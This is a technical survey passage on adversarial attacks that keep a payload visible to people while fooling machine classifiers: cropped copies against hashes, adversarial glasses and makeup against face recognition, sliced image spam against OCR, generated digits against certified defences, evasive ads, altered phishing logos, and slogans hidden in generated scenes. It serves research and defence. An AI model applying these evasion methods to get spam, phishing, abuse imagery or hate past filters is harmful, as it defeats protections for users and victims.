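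If a pirate crops a picture to the middle 70% of its width and height, 51% of its area is lost, and the hashing program stretches what remains to fill its square. A boxer who stood 20% of the way across the frame now stands at $(0.20 - 0.15)/0.70$, or about 7%. All the broad areas of light and dark have moved and grown, so many of the hash's bits flip, although both boxers are still in view. Adding a wide border has a similar effect because it shrinks everything towards the middle. Compression, by contrast, mostly alters fine detail, which the hash has already discarded.

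Whether a crop preserves the content depends on the picture. The same crop applied to Ana's photograph might cut off the card she is holding. Robustness tests seldom check for such losses, but *VL-Dedup* (2026), a study of finding duplicate records, checked whether its edits removed the main subject. Two AI systems inspected a mildly edited and a strongly edited copy of each of 1,362 photographs. Neither judged the subject missing from any mild copy. Both judged it missing from five of the strong copies, and at least one judged it missing from ten. However, a picture that kept Ana but lost her card would pass this check, even though it would be useless to someone advertising trainers.

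### How often edited copies still match

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) ran the broadest recent test, reported in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. They built a registry of 98,985 product photographs and made 35 edited versions of each of 2,000 registered images, with edits including compression, colour changes, crops, rotations and collages. A copy counted as detected if the matcher ranked the right original first and the score passed a strict threshold. The table also shows how often the right original ranked first, regardless of the threshold, after a crop that kept 70% of each side.

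| Matcher | Copies detected, all edits | Original ranked first after the crop |
|---|---|---|
| ISCC Image-Code, a perceptual hash | 42.7% | 12% |
| DINOv2 (small version) | 61.2% | 91% |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 98% |

Nearly every method still matched pictures after compression, rescaling and changes of colour or brightness. The hashes failed when the picture's geometry changed, and almost all of them failed after a 15-degree rotation. Padding was an exception for the ISCC code, which first trims plain borders and so found every picture with a 25% border.

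Reframing was harder than cropping for every matcher. When Kazempourradi and colleagues pasted the registered picture at half size onto another photograph, the best method found 58% of the originals and the hashes found none. When they placed it in a screenshot template, the best method found 18%. The registered picture fills only part of such an image, so a single fingerprint of the whole frame mostly describes the surroundings, which a viewer can easily ignore.

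The same pattern appeared in video. Seven of eight methods ranked the right clip first for more than 80% of simulated screen recordings, which resemble footage filmed off a television. When the clip played at half size inside another clip, no method found more than 20%. In a separate test on 30 clips, the typical clip no longer matched for five of the eight methods after the frame was trimmed to 90% of its width and height. These rates are rough because the video collection had only 120 registered clips of five seconds each.

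Other studies report quite different rates. *A-Tag* (2026), which describes a file-tagging system, gives a recovery rate of 95.2% for images at 50% of their original size, and close to 99% without such extreme cases. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) says that rotating, stretching and cutting out objects are common in real copying. Its matcher found only 36.8% of the copies in the NDEC test set at a threshold where 90% of the reported matches were correct. These rates can't be compared directly because each study chose its own edits, images and threshold.

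A copy detector's score also depends on which photographs it is tested on. Much of this research uses DISC21, which has a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are true copies (*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, 2025). On a subset of DISC21, Kazempourradi and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.917 for the winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest and 0.444 for DINOv2, where 1 is perfect. On the product photographs, the two scored 0.815 and 0.703. The contest winner was trained on edits from the same software library that produced the DISC21 queries, so DISC21 scores overstate its lead on other images.

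### Where to set the threshold

A looser threshold catches more edited copies but also flags more unrelated images. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset and how its makers removed duplicates, shows this for pHash. Pictures whose hashes differed by two bits were copies that looked identical. A four-bit threshold also matched versions with slightly different resolution or colour. Looser thresholds began to group unrelated pictures with the same layout, such as a bee, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background.

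Kazempourradi and colleagues tested DINOv2 together with a second check, which required the two pictures to share at least 12 matching local details. Loosening the DINOv2 threshold raised the share of edited copies detected from 60.4% to 79.3%. It also raised the number of false matches from 104 to 4,390 (0.4% to 16.4%) among 26,820 queries made from images outside the registry.

The size of the registry makes this worse. If the average chance of a false match is $p$ for each comparison, an innocent upload collects

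$$N p$$

false matches on average. With $p = 10^{-7}$, the strict setting in the table above, a registry of 98,985 images gives about one false match per hundred innocent uploads. A registry of ten million gives one per upload. Getting back to one in a hundred would take $p = 10^{-9}$, a rate so low that the benchmark had too few images to measure it.

Near-copies cause many of the false matches. A real catalogue has the same artwork on several phone cases, or the same ring with a different stone. The researchers removed thousands of such pictures before scoring. When they left them in and set the threshold to let 1% of unregistered queries through, every method detected less than a quarter of the edited copies. Checking local details didn't solve this, because near-copies share those details too. Whatever the value of $\tau$, someone still has to decide how finely to describe content, such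 as whether a recoloured phone case is the same picture or a different one.

A model that recognises visibly edited pictures can still miss pictures with invisible changes. SSCD and DINOv2 recognised most cropped pictures, but a white-box attacker evaded both on all 100 test images by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. An attacker can also make an unrelated picture match a registered one. With changes of up to 4/255, this worked against SSCD for 60% of pictures and against the contest winner for 87%. A looser threshold makes such forgeries easier, because the forged fingerprint doesn't have to come as close to its target. It also makes innocent images more likely to match by accident.

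Owners who can alter a picture before publishing it can also hide a watermark in it. On the same edited copies, one watermark survived in 62% of cases and DINOv2 found 61%, while at least one of the two worked in 69%. Using the two together helps only slightly because large crops, strong rotations and collages defeat both.

### Matching images of abuse

Platforms also use matching to find known child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. People who repost such images face a content-preserving constraint because they need viewers to see what the original showed or, as with the harasser discussed earlier, to recognise the victim. Researchers have generally found that matchers catch ordinary reposts but don't reliably stop a determined attacker. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the designers of perceptual hashes had harmless processing in mind, and that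 researchers have since evaded widely used hashes. The absence of a match is therefore weak evidence that an image is harmless.

The threshold matters even more here, because a false match can lead to someone being accused of a serious crime. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) observes that a larger threshold would make detection of illicit images more robust, as long as it didn't also flag benign ones. Its experiments allowed a false positive rate of 1%, which would produce 10,000 false flags in a million harmless photographs.

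### Recognisable, undisguised, unedited

A face recogniser works much like a copyright matcher, but it has to connect different photographs of one person. A network turns each face into a list of numbers $E(x)$, called an embedding, and the system accepts two faces as the same person if the angle between their embeddings is small:

$$\cos\big(E(x),\, E(y)\big) \ge \tau.$$

Researchers often set the threshold $\tau$ so that one in a thousand comparisons between different people is wrongly accepted as a match. With a watch list of 1,000 people, that means an average of one false match for every passer-by who isn't on the list.

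Work on fooling image classifiers often fails to distinguish three constraints: people may have to recognise the person, the person may have to look undisguised, and the image may have to look unedited. An image can fail any one of these and still meet the other two.

| Picture of Ana | People recognise her | She looks undisguised | The image looks unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her photograph with a strong purple tint | yes | yes | no |
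| An untouched photograph of her in huge, garish glasses | yes | no | yes |
| An untouched photograph of her in a carnival mask | no | no | yes |
| Her photograph with a stranger's face blended in seamlessly | no | yes | yes |

Which of these an attacker needs depends on who is watching. If Ana shares a photograph with friends, they have to recognise her, but she may not mind if they notice the editing. If she wants to get past a camera and a guard, like the banned visitors in the earlier example, she needs only the second, to look undisguised. The camera takes its own picture, so there is no editing for anyone to notice.

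#### Glasses and makeup

The best-known study of worn accessories is by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a crime*, who printed patterns on the frames of glasses. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a survey, describes the procedure. The program placed a plain-coloured frame on photographs of the wearer and adjusted its colours by gradient descent. To impersonate a person $t$, it looked for one pattern $n$, confined to the frame, that worked across a whole set $X$ of photographs:

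$$\min_{n} \sum_{x \in X} L(x + n,\, t).$$

The researchers summed the loss over many photographs, which kept the pattern effective when the wearer moved slightly. They also favoured smooth patterns, then printed the result on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer and stuck it to a pair of glasses. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, and the colours within that area could change by any amount, so the pictures fall far outside the usual norm balls.

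The experimenters knew who was wearing the glasses, so they could count a different name from the recogniser as an error without judging identity from the pictures. This gives a reliable true label, but it doesn't establish that acquaintances would recognise the wearer or that a guard would find nothing odd. Acquaintances very likely would recognise the wearer, since glasses leave most of the face uncovered. The guard's reaction is less certain. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), another survey, records a later complaint that the frames were still conspicuous. Sharif and several of the same colleagues made inconspicuousness an explicit aim in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019). According to *Face De-Identification* (2026), their generator learned from real eyeglass designs because nobody could write down a formula for "inconspicuous".

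Makeup can look more ordinary than patterned frames. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) filmed participants with two cameras connected to a face recogniser. The system identified them in 47.57% of frames when they wore no makeup, 33.73% when they wore natural-looking makeup applied at random, and 1.22% when they wore makeup designed by the attack. The random makeup served as a control, showing that makeup alone accounts for only a modest part of the drop. Even without makeup, the system failed to identify participants in more than half the frames.

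Whether makeup looks like a disguise depends on who is wearing it. Several privacy tools digitally add makeup to photographs, but according to *Machine Pareidolia* (2026), the results look unnatural, particularly on men and on people with darker skin. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) limits the changes to chosen areas and keeps the other facial details. That should help friends recognise the person, but even neatly applied lipstick can surprise them if the person never wears any.

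#### A new face that friends still recognise

In *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that friends recognise a person in a photograph by the hair, the clothes, the setting and a rough impression of the face, and hardly ever by details such as the distance between the eyes. A face recogniser depends on such details, so the researchers' tool, PerceptFace, alters them and preserves the general impression.

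One network learns to change a face's identity while keeping its expression, pose and other attributes. A second network chooses the new identity. Its training balances two aims, and up to a constant factor it minimises

$$\max\big(c,\ \cos(E(x), E(x'))\big) \;+\; D(x, x') \;+\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, \| M_i \odot (x - x') \|_2 .$$

The first term lowers the similarity between the old and new embeddings, but only down to a floor $c$. $D$ is a learned measure of how different two pictures look. The sum adds a separate penalty for each part of the face, where $M_i$ marks out the part and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. Earlier research found that people are more sensitive to changes in some features than in others, so the mouth and eyes get higher weights (0.229 and 0.223) than the skin (0.174).

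Wang and colleagues then tested whether people could still recognise the person in an altered photograph. They chose ten celebrities, to imitate the familiarity between friends, and showed each of 30 participants sheets of nine photographs. On each sheet, three photographs showed the celebrity, including one altered by PerceptFace, and six showed other people. Participants had to pick out all the pictures of the celebrity and could skip anyone they didn't know. Of 564 valid answers, 513 (90.96%) included the altered photograph.

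This is much better evidence than a similarity score, because people who knew the face had to find it among others. But the test was lenient, since participants knew whom to look for and the researchers favoured frontal photographs that included the upper body, so hair and clothing could help. The 9% miss rate would be easier to interpret alongside the miss rate for the untouched photographs on the same sheets.

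Four face-recognition networks failed to match between 90.7% and 98.9% of the altered faces with their originals. Amazon's commercial service failed on all of them, and the Face++ service on at least 99%. Fawkes, an older privacy tool that adds faint noise, prevented a match on 17% to 19% of the same test faces with Amazon's service and 2% to 3% with Face++.

In a separate survey, participants chose which tool's output they would use. PerceptFace received 64.5% of the choices, Fawkes 27.17%, a makeup tool 4.5%, and two tools that replace the face altogether received none. Wang and colleagues think participants disliked Fawkes's visible noise, the makeup tool's flashy makeup, and the loss of the person's identity with the other two. A single vote can't confirm this, because it doesn't separate the three constraints. A participant may reject a picture because the woman in it no longer looks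 like Ana, because her makeup is too obvious, or because the picture looks doctored.

Whether the recogniser is making a mistake depends on the oracle $o$. PerceptFace changes the proportions of Ana's face in ways that a casual viewer would miss, though Wang and colleagues accept that careful analysis would tell the altered face from the original. If $o$ is a friend glancing at a holiday photograph, the picture still shows Ana and the recogniser is wrong, but if $o$ is an examiner comparing the two faces feature by feature, the recogniser is right that they differ.

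### When the attacker is the one who needs protection

Formally, privacy tools of this kind are content-preserving attacks, because friends must still recognise the person. But the "attacker" is an ordinary person who doesn't want to be tracked, and the "defender" may be a company collecting faces without permission. Making face recognition more robust takes protection away from this user, even though it sounds like an improvement in security.

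The reversal also changes the timing. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a significant advantage when the attacker has to move first. A pirate needs to evade the copyright filter only until the boxing match is over. Someone who posts a protected photograph can't update the copies that others have saved, but the recogniser's owner can retrain it for years. Wang and colleagues say that tools such as Fawkes therefore give a "false sense of privacy". These tools rely on weaknesses that later recognisers may not have.

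Their alternative is to replace the face's identity instead of hiding it, so that a better recogniser would only detect the new identity more accurately. They advise against using a real person's identity, since the system might then name somebody who was never there. This approach should stay effective longer than added noise, but it isn't permanent. PerceptFace did slightly worse against two of the smaller networks, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to those networks relying partly on a coarse impression of the face. The tool preserves that impression so that friends can still recognise Ana. A recogniser built to use it, together with hair, clothes and setting, could therefore identify her much as they do.

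## Images built to carry a required payload

A privacy tool has to start from Ana's own photograph, because her friends must recognise her in the result. A spammer selling trainers can instead draw a new picture for every mailing, with the offer in any lettering on any background. This attacker is content-constrained, with the offer as the payload $P$ and no original whose label could be copied. A spammer can check each picture by eye, but a researcher who needs thousands of attack images has to find a source of pictures that reliably carry the payload.

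### Spam drawn as a picture

Early spam filters analyzed an email's text. According to *Trends in Combating Image Spam E-mails* (2012), spammers responded by putting the advertisement inside an image, which mail programs displayed automatically and text filters couldn't read. The review cites an estimate by the security company McAfee that image spam made up about 30% of all email spam.

Filters then added optical character recognition (OCR), which converts a picture of text into text. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, studied this approach. To see what it demands of the spammer, let $M$ be a message that the text filter $t$ recognises as spam. Let $h(x)$ be the text a person reads in picture $x$, and $r(x)$ the text that OCR extracts. The spammer needs a picture with

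$$h(x) = M \quad\text{and}\quad t\big(r(x)\big) = \text{harmless}.$$

Plain lettering on a blank background no longer gets spam past filters, because OCR reads it as well as people do. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Spam Detection* (2022) describes two further kinds of spam image. A sliced image consists of several smaller pictures that fit together, so a filter that examines them one by one never processes the whole message. A randomised image has changes to individual pixels that readers barely notice. Spammers also distort the letters themselves. *DeepCapture* (2020) notes that they can use abnormal characters that people can read but typical OCR programs fail to recognise.

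*A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) explains that random changes to an image evade signatures, which identify known spam images, while obscured text evades OCR. A spammer who sends the same advertisement to a million people needs both. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) describes spammers who arbitrarily alter a template image so that each copy has a different signature.

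Slicing is the easiest of these tricks to undo. The filter in *VBSF* (2025) renders the whole email as the recipient would see it, which puts the pieces back together, and then runs OCR on the result. Rendering also defeats "hidden salting", in which the spammer manipulates an email's formatting code so that the text it contains differs from the text on the screen.

Distorted letters are harder to handle because the filter has to read them. *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2007) proposed looking for the distortion itself. Spammers then risk detection even if they don't obscure the text, because OCR can read clear text. But a harmless party invitation may also have ornate lettering on a busy background, so the filter has to tolerate some obscured text. Other filters classify the image by its general appearance without reading the text. *DeepCapture*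 does this partly because OCR is slow.

OCR could also serve as a partial automatic test of whether a picture's message is readable. If a program can read the offer, a person almost certainly can. The test fails on the images a researcher would want to check, though, because the pictures that get past an OCR filter are mostly the ones OCR can't read.

### Why there is no distance to measure

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real spam image and point out that its maker drew all of it from scratch, so it has no starting point. Without a starting image $x$, there is no centre for a norm ball.

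The spammer's own template is a poor substitute for measuring distance because the spammer can replace it at any time, though distance from it may help a defender catch near-copies within a single mailing.

A picture's distance from the nearest image in a collection of known spam doesn't show whether it carries an advertisement either. Suppose an advertisement for trainers has black letters on white, and the spammer switches to white letters on black. Every pixel value changes by the full range, the largest change any norm can register, but the offer reads exactly as before. The distance does measure how unfamiliar the picture is, which may affect whether the filter errs.

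Robust accuracy has no meaning here either, since it averages over images that the attacker is given.

### Generating digits that fool a classifier

Song and colleagues describe an attacker who replaces a stop sign with a new one made to fool self-driving cars. The new sign could differ from the old one in lettering and size, as long as people still recognised it as a stop sign. The researchers imitated this attacker with a generative network that produces new pictures of a requested class.

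The GAN generator $g(z, y)$ turns a latent code $z$ into a picture with a requested label $y$, such as the digit 3. An auxiliary classifier $c$, trained alongside it, learns to predict the digit, and training rewards the generator for pictures that look real and that $c$ labels as requested. After training, $g(z, 3)$ should be a new handwritten 3 for almost any $z$. The requested label then serves as the true label, as the original image's label does in a norm-ball attack.

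If the generator were perfect, its outputs would be exactly the realistic pictures, and an attacker could in principle find every mistake of a classifier $f$ by trying every $z$ and $y$. In practice, Song and colleagues search by gradient descent. For a wrong label $t$, they minimise

$$-\log f\big(t \mid g(z,y)\big) \;+\; \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\; 0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c\big(y \mid g(z,y)\big),$$

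where $f(t \mid x)$ is the classifier's confidence in label $t$ for picture $x$, $c(y \mid x)$ is the auxiliary classifier's confidence in $y$, and $m$ is the length of the code.

The first term falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. The second compares $z$ with a random code $z^0$ drawn at the start. It is zero while every entry of $z$ stays within $\epsilon$ of its starting value, and grows beyond that; for MNIST, $\epsilon$ was 0.1. Without this term, the search might end at the same picture of a 3 every time. The third term is lower for pictures that the auxiliary classifier still labels $y$. Song and colleagues hoped that this classifier's mistakes would be largely unrelated to those of $f$, so that it could serve as a separate check on the content.

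The settings they list for MNIST have $\lambda_2 = 0$, so they didn't use the second opinion when searching for digits. They did use it for house numbers and faces.

The program draws a random code, takes 100 to 500 gradient steps on MNIST, and checks whether the classifier gives a wrong label. If not, it starts again with a new code. The random code resembles a starting point, except that the attacker draws it and can discard it.

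The norm-ball attack is a special case. If the generator is replaced with a lookup that returns a test image with a little adjustable noise added, and the search cannot move to another image, the result is essentially the gradient attack on a given picture.

#### What happened to the certified defences

Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST networks with provable robustness guarantees. For each network, they generated 1,000 images for each digit that the network misclassified, and asked paid workers what the images showed. An image counted as a successful attack if most of the workers who saw it named the intended digit.

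| Defence | Intended digit confirmed, all digits | Digit 1 | Range for the other nine digits | Certified limit on norm-ball attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 86.6% | 48.3% | 80.8% to 96.8% | 35.0% |
| Kolter and Wong | 88.8% | 57.3% | 81.4% to 96.3% | 5.8% |

The last column follows from the proofs. Kolter and Wong's network provably classifies 94.2% of MNIST images correctly under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, so a norm-ball attack within that limit can succeed on at most the remaining 5.8%.

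Both proofs are still correct, because they cover only pictures within 0.1 of particular MNIST images, and a generated picture doesn't have to be near any of those. If a generated 3 fell within 0.1 of a certified 3 from the dataset, the network would be guaranteed to label it a 3, and the search would reject it as a failure. Any generated 3 that fools the network must therefore be more than 0.1 away from every certified 3. Song and colleagues say that they haven't broken the defence, because they assume a different attacker.

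The two percentages are also shares of different sets of images. The 5.8% is a share of MNIST images, while the 88.8% is a share of the attack's output after the program had removed every picture that the network got right. The 88.8% is therefore not the network's error rate on new digits. The experiment shows that valid errors exist outside the dataset and that a search can find thousands of them, but it doesn't show what fraction of all possible digits they make up.

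The method was weakest on the digit 1, where about half of the pictures that fooled the networks no longer looked like a 1 to most of the workers. This is probably because a 1 is little more than a single stroke, so a change that makes a network misclassify it often makes people see a different digit too. With $\lambda_2$ at zero, nothing in the formula directly discouraged this. If Song and colleagues had trusted the requested label, they would have counted all of these pictures as successes.

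#### Why the search finds errors

Song and colleagues explain the errors by applying Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument to the latent code instead of the pixels. Many small changes, one in each entry of the code, can add up to a different label from the classifier. The same changes could instead turn the generated 3 into an 8, but Song and colleagues argue that this is less likely because a generator turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. Under strong assumptions about random weights, a function with few inputs and many outputs is less sensitive to small changes, on average per output, than one with many inputs and few outputs. Under those assumptions, the classifier is more likely to be wrong when it disagrees with the generator. The argument fits most digits but fails for the whole class of 1s.

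#### Realistic pictures, other networks

A norm-ball attack can match these success rates if it is allowed larger changes. With budgets of 0.31 and 0.2, it fooled the two certified networks on 86.0% and 83.5% of images, but the images looked obviously altered. When people saw one beside a real MNIST digit, they picked out the altered image 92.9% of the time for the first network and 87.6% for the second. They picked out the generated digits 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People would score 76.8% if they spotted the difference in about 54% of pairs and guessed in the rest. The generated digits are good enough for an attacker who only has to deliver a recognisable digit, but not yet for one who has to get past a person checking the images carefully.

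Adversarial training didn't stop the attack either. Against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, 85.2% of the generated pictures showed the intended digit and received the wrong label the attack targeted. The best published norm-ball attack on that network had succeeded on 10.4% of images. The generative attack succeeded 84.2% of the time on house numbers and 91.1% of the time on faces, where the task was to tell women from men.

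Most of these errors were specific to the network under attack. Song and colleagues took the pictures made against Mądry and colleagues' network, kept those whose digit the workers had confirmed, and gave them to other classifiers. An ordinary network labelled 92.7% of them correctly, compared with 99.3% of ordinary digits. The accuracy of Kolter and Wong's network fell from 98.2% to 84.3%, and to 63.0% when the attack could also add noise of up to 0.3 per pixel. These effects are modest, but the mistakes are the classifiers' because workers had already confirmed the digits.

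*AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) removed the search. It trains a generator on ordinary pictures, then retrains it so that its outputs fool a chosen classifier while staying close to what the original generator would have produced from the same code. Each random code then yields an attack image. Producing 1,000 images took 0.2 seconds, compared with at least two and a half minutes for Song and colleagues' method. Against four MNIST networks trained on multi-step norm-ball attacks, AT-GAN succeeded 90.0% to 99.7% of the time, and the older method 44.5% to 87.8%. However, closeness to another generator's output is weaker evidence than workers' votes that an image shows the intended content, and a figure in the paper marks some of the generated samples as unrealistic.

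### Advertisements that a blocker must not recognise

An online advertisement often carries both a sales message and a disclosure that it is an advertisement, because US regulators and similar agencies elsewhere require advertisements to be clearly recognisable. Many advertising networks meet this rule with a "Sponsored" caption or a small standard icon called AdChoices. Users must be able to see both the message and the disclosure, even if they have installed an ad blocker.

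In their study of ad blockers, Tramèr and colleagues explain that a blocker might look for the ad disclosure because an ad network that removed or disguised it would risk breaking the rules. The disclosure therefore seems harder to tamper with than a web address. The weakness is that it only has to be recognisable to people. Many variants of the AdChoices icon are in use despite the official guidelines, so a blocker has to recognise many versions even when ad networks are honest.

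Some tricks for evading ad blockers resemble those used in image spam. A page can assemble an image from fragments, which defeats a blocker that examines each file separately. Facebook has repeatedly scrambled the code behind its "Sponsored" caption without changing what users see. As with sliced spam, a blocker can counter these tricks by analyzing the page as it appears on the screen. It then depends on a visual classifier, which Tramèr and colleagues expect to become the next target.

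Attacks on seven visual detectors misled them with a 100% success rate. The detectors ranged from a perceptual hash and an OCR program to neural networks that find advertisements in screenshots. For the screenshot detectors, a single pattern worked on nearly every combination of website and advertisement, so an ad network wouldn't need to compute a new one each time. The ad network can also prepare the attack in advance, while the ad blocker has to decide in close to real time.

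The altered advertisement should still carry its original payload because the changes are small. Tramèr and colleagues limited their size under an $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm and describe them as imperceptible. An advertiser who designs an advertisement from scratch could also change the wording, layout and colours, which should make evasion even easier.

Attackers can also make the same blockers hide content that isn't advertising. In one demonstration, a Facebook user posted an altered picture that made a blocker classify another user's harmless post as an advertisement and remove it. The picture had to look ordinary and appear in the attacker's own post, and the user whose post was removed never interacted with it.

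### Logos on phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a real company's site to collect passwords. Its payload is the company's brand. The victim must recognize the brand, so the page has to display it without arousing suspicion.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found that attackers often alter the logo to evade detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands. Users and detectors both rely on the logo to identify the site. One altered page showed the Facebook name in capital letters and a different font. People can still read the name, but the logo no longer has the shape the detector recognizes. The paper also discusses pixel changes that are hard for people to see, but the altered Facebook logo suggests that real attackers may not need them.

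An altered logo might evade the detector but make the victim suspicious. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) measured how often people recognise phishing pages, using 7,050 judgements of web pages. Participants recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages and 62% overall of those that attackers had altered to evade detectors. Among the altered pages, the rate was 63% for those found on the real web and 85% for laboratory pages in which the alteration was a typing error.

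A successful attack needs the page to pass the detector and then deceive a person. On these figures, people fail to recognize an ordinary phishing page 49% of the time and an altered page from the web 37% of the time. Altering the page therefore helps the attacker only if the altered page gets past the detector at least 1.3 times as often as the ordinary one. For a page with a typing error, which people fail to recognize 15% of the time, the factor is about 3.3. Participants whose task was to judge pages were probably more alert than people hurrying through their email, so alterations may reduce deception less in practice. Still, a paper that reports only how often altered pages evade the detector doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds.

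### Hateful messages inside harmless scenes

Gilmer and colleagues describe a "content troll", whose only aim is to get something objectionable onto a social media service. The troll can use any picture in which viewers can see the offensive content. An attacker can now use Stable Diffusion with ControlNet, an add-on that makes the generated picture follow a supplied shape, to arrange a harmless scene so that its parts spell out a slogan.

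*Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) checked 1,860 pictures generated to carry 62 hateful messages and found that 1,571 of them, about 84%, did so, some overtly and some subtly. The other 289 did not convey their message. Including them and counting each as a missed detection would have made the moderation tools look worse than they are.

Six moderation classifiers each detected fewer than 24.5% of the pictures that carried a message, and nine vision-language models each detected fewer than 10.2%. The study attributes these low rates to the part of the models that processes the image, which captures surface detail but misses the larger pattern. Models released since the study may do better.

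A classifier that outputs "village in the snow" describes the scene correctly but fails as a filter, because the picture's contents $C(x)$ also include the slogan. Pictures with subtle slogans are difficult to score, since someone has to decide how many viewers must notice a slogan before it counts as present.

### When the defender builds the image

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, for example by asking visitors to pick out the pictures of a goldfish. Each picture should be recognisable to people but not to a bot's classifier. This is a content-constrained attack with the roles reversed, because the website's defender makes the adversarial image and the intruder owns the classifier. The payload is the goldfish, which honest visitors must be able to recognise quickly.

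*Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates such pictures without a source photograph, which avoids copyright problems. The designer supplies a class name. A language model expands it into a sentence such as "A goldfish swims in the bowl", and a diffusion model turns the sentence into a picture. During generation, the program uses gradients from classifiers to steer the picture towards a wrong label. The designer doesn't know which classifier a bot will use, so the stronger version of the method combines three known classifiers.

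Pictures made with three classifiers fooled four others between 95.4% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the combination. These rates probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the published algorithm tests each intermediate picture on the target classifier and stops as soon as that classifier errs. A website can't do this with a bot's private software. A simpler version that used only ResNet-50 fooled five other networks on 61.3% to 89.3% of pictures, higher rates than those of attacks that recolour or regenerate a given photograph. That comparison also favours the new method, because it can generate any goldfish, while the other attacks must keep the one in the photograph.

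Whether the pictures show the required content is less certain than whether they fool classifiers. Du and colleagues scored the content with CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, and report no trial with human solvers. When the prompt was a bare class name, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time, but CLIP scores fell and some pictures were wrong or unrealistic. A picture that shows no goldfish easily fools a goldfish classifier, but human visitors would fail the test too.

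Even a valid CAPTCHA image may not stay effective, because the website has to publish its CAPTCHAs first, and the bot's owner can then collect them and train on them. Someone who posts a protected photograph is also in the position of having to publish first.

### Payloads that a program can test

Malware is the clearest contrast with all these images. Its payload is a function, such as copying files to the attacker, and a researcher can check that the disguised program still performs it by running the program in a sealed environment. Attackers have great freedom because many different programs do the same thing. Gilmer and colleagues mention viruses that encrypt their payload and randomise the routine that decrypts it, so that copies look different but behave the same.

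*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* defines preserved meaning by a suite of automated tests $\Upsilon$. When an attacker turns an object $z$ into $z' = T(z)$, the meaning is preserved if $z'$ passes the tests. If no test checks whether a program still copies files, a version that has lost this ability can still count as preserving the program's meaning. But researchers can inspect the tests, add to them and rerun them on a million programs overnight, which they can't do with a panel of human judges.

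The paper lists four constraints on any attack that has to produce a real object, one of which is preserving meaning. The same constraints apply to a spam picture, though what each one requires is different.

| Constraint | Disguised malware | Spam picture |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations: the changes the attacker can make automatically | edits to the code that still give a working program | any drawing at all, since the spammer makes the whole picture |
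| Preserved semantics: the object keeps its meaning | it passes the automated tests | people can still read the offer |
| Plausibility: an analyst would believe it is a genuine object | it looks like an ordinary program on inspection | often unnecessary, since a garish advertisement still advertises |
| Robustness to preprocessing: the attack survives routine processing that involves no machine learning | it works after a tool strips out unused code | it works after the mail server resizes the picture or renders the email |

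The last constraint rules out many attacks that look strong in the laboratory. Sliced spam violates it once a filter renders the email, and faint pixel noise may violate it when a server compresses the picture. According to the paper, the properties that preprocessing destroys are often fragile features that the classifier should never have learned to rely on. A bot can also clean up a picture before classifying it, so Du and colleagues tested their CAPTCHAs against four kinds of cleaning or randomisation, some of which use machine learning. Between 95.7% and 100% of the pictures still fooled the classifier, compared with 53.8% to 82.8% for the best earlier method.

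A program can run that check on a million images, just as it can check which transformations the attacker used, but it can't confirm that a picture still shows a goldfish by executing the picture.

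## Checking content with human judges

A person has to look at a CAPTCHA picture to confirm that it shows a goldfish, so researchers pay people to do this, mostly through online services that offer small tasks for small fees. The results depend on what question the researchers ask and how they combine the answers.

### Three questions about one picture

Researchers have asked judges three different questions, and each tests a different limit on the attacker.

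| Question | What the judge needs | Limit it tests |
|---|---|---|
| What does this show? | the picture alone | content-constrained: the required kind of content is there |
| Is this the same thing as that? | the original, or knowledge of the person in it | content-preserving: the original's particular content survived |
| Does this look edited or fake? | the picture alone, sometimes with a real one for comparison | non-suspicious: a person would take it for an ordinary input |

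In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked the first and third questions and got very different answers. Their attack uses StyleGAN, a generator that builds a picture from two sets of numbers. The style numbers control broad features, such as the camera's viewpoint or the furniture in a bedroom, and the noise numbers control fine detail. The attack adjusts one set by gradient descent, usually for two to ten steps, until the classifier makes a mistake.

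The researchers made 2,400 attack images of each kind, covering ten types of scene plus cars and cats. Three workers labeled each image from a list, and the researchers used the majority label. In a second experiment, workers sorted images into real photographs and generated ones.

| Images | Majority chose the intended class | Workers labelled the image "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, no attack | not reported | 74.7% |
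| Attack on the noise numbers | 99.7% | 74.3% |
| Attack on the style numbers | 98.7% | 70.8% |

The last column gives a share of images, not an average quality rating. If both experiments used the same style-based images, at least 27.9% of them (98.7 minus 70.8) showed the intended class but looked fake.

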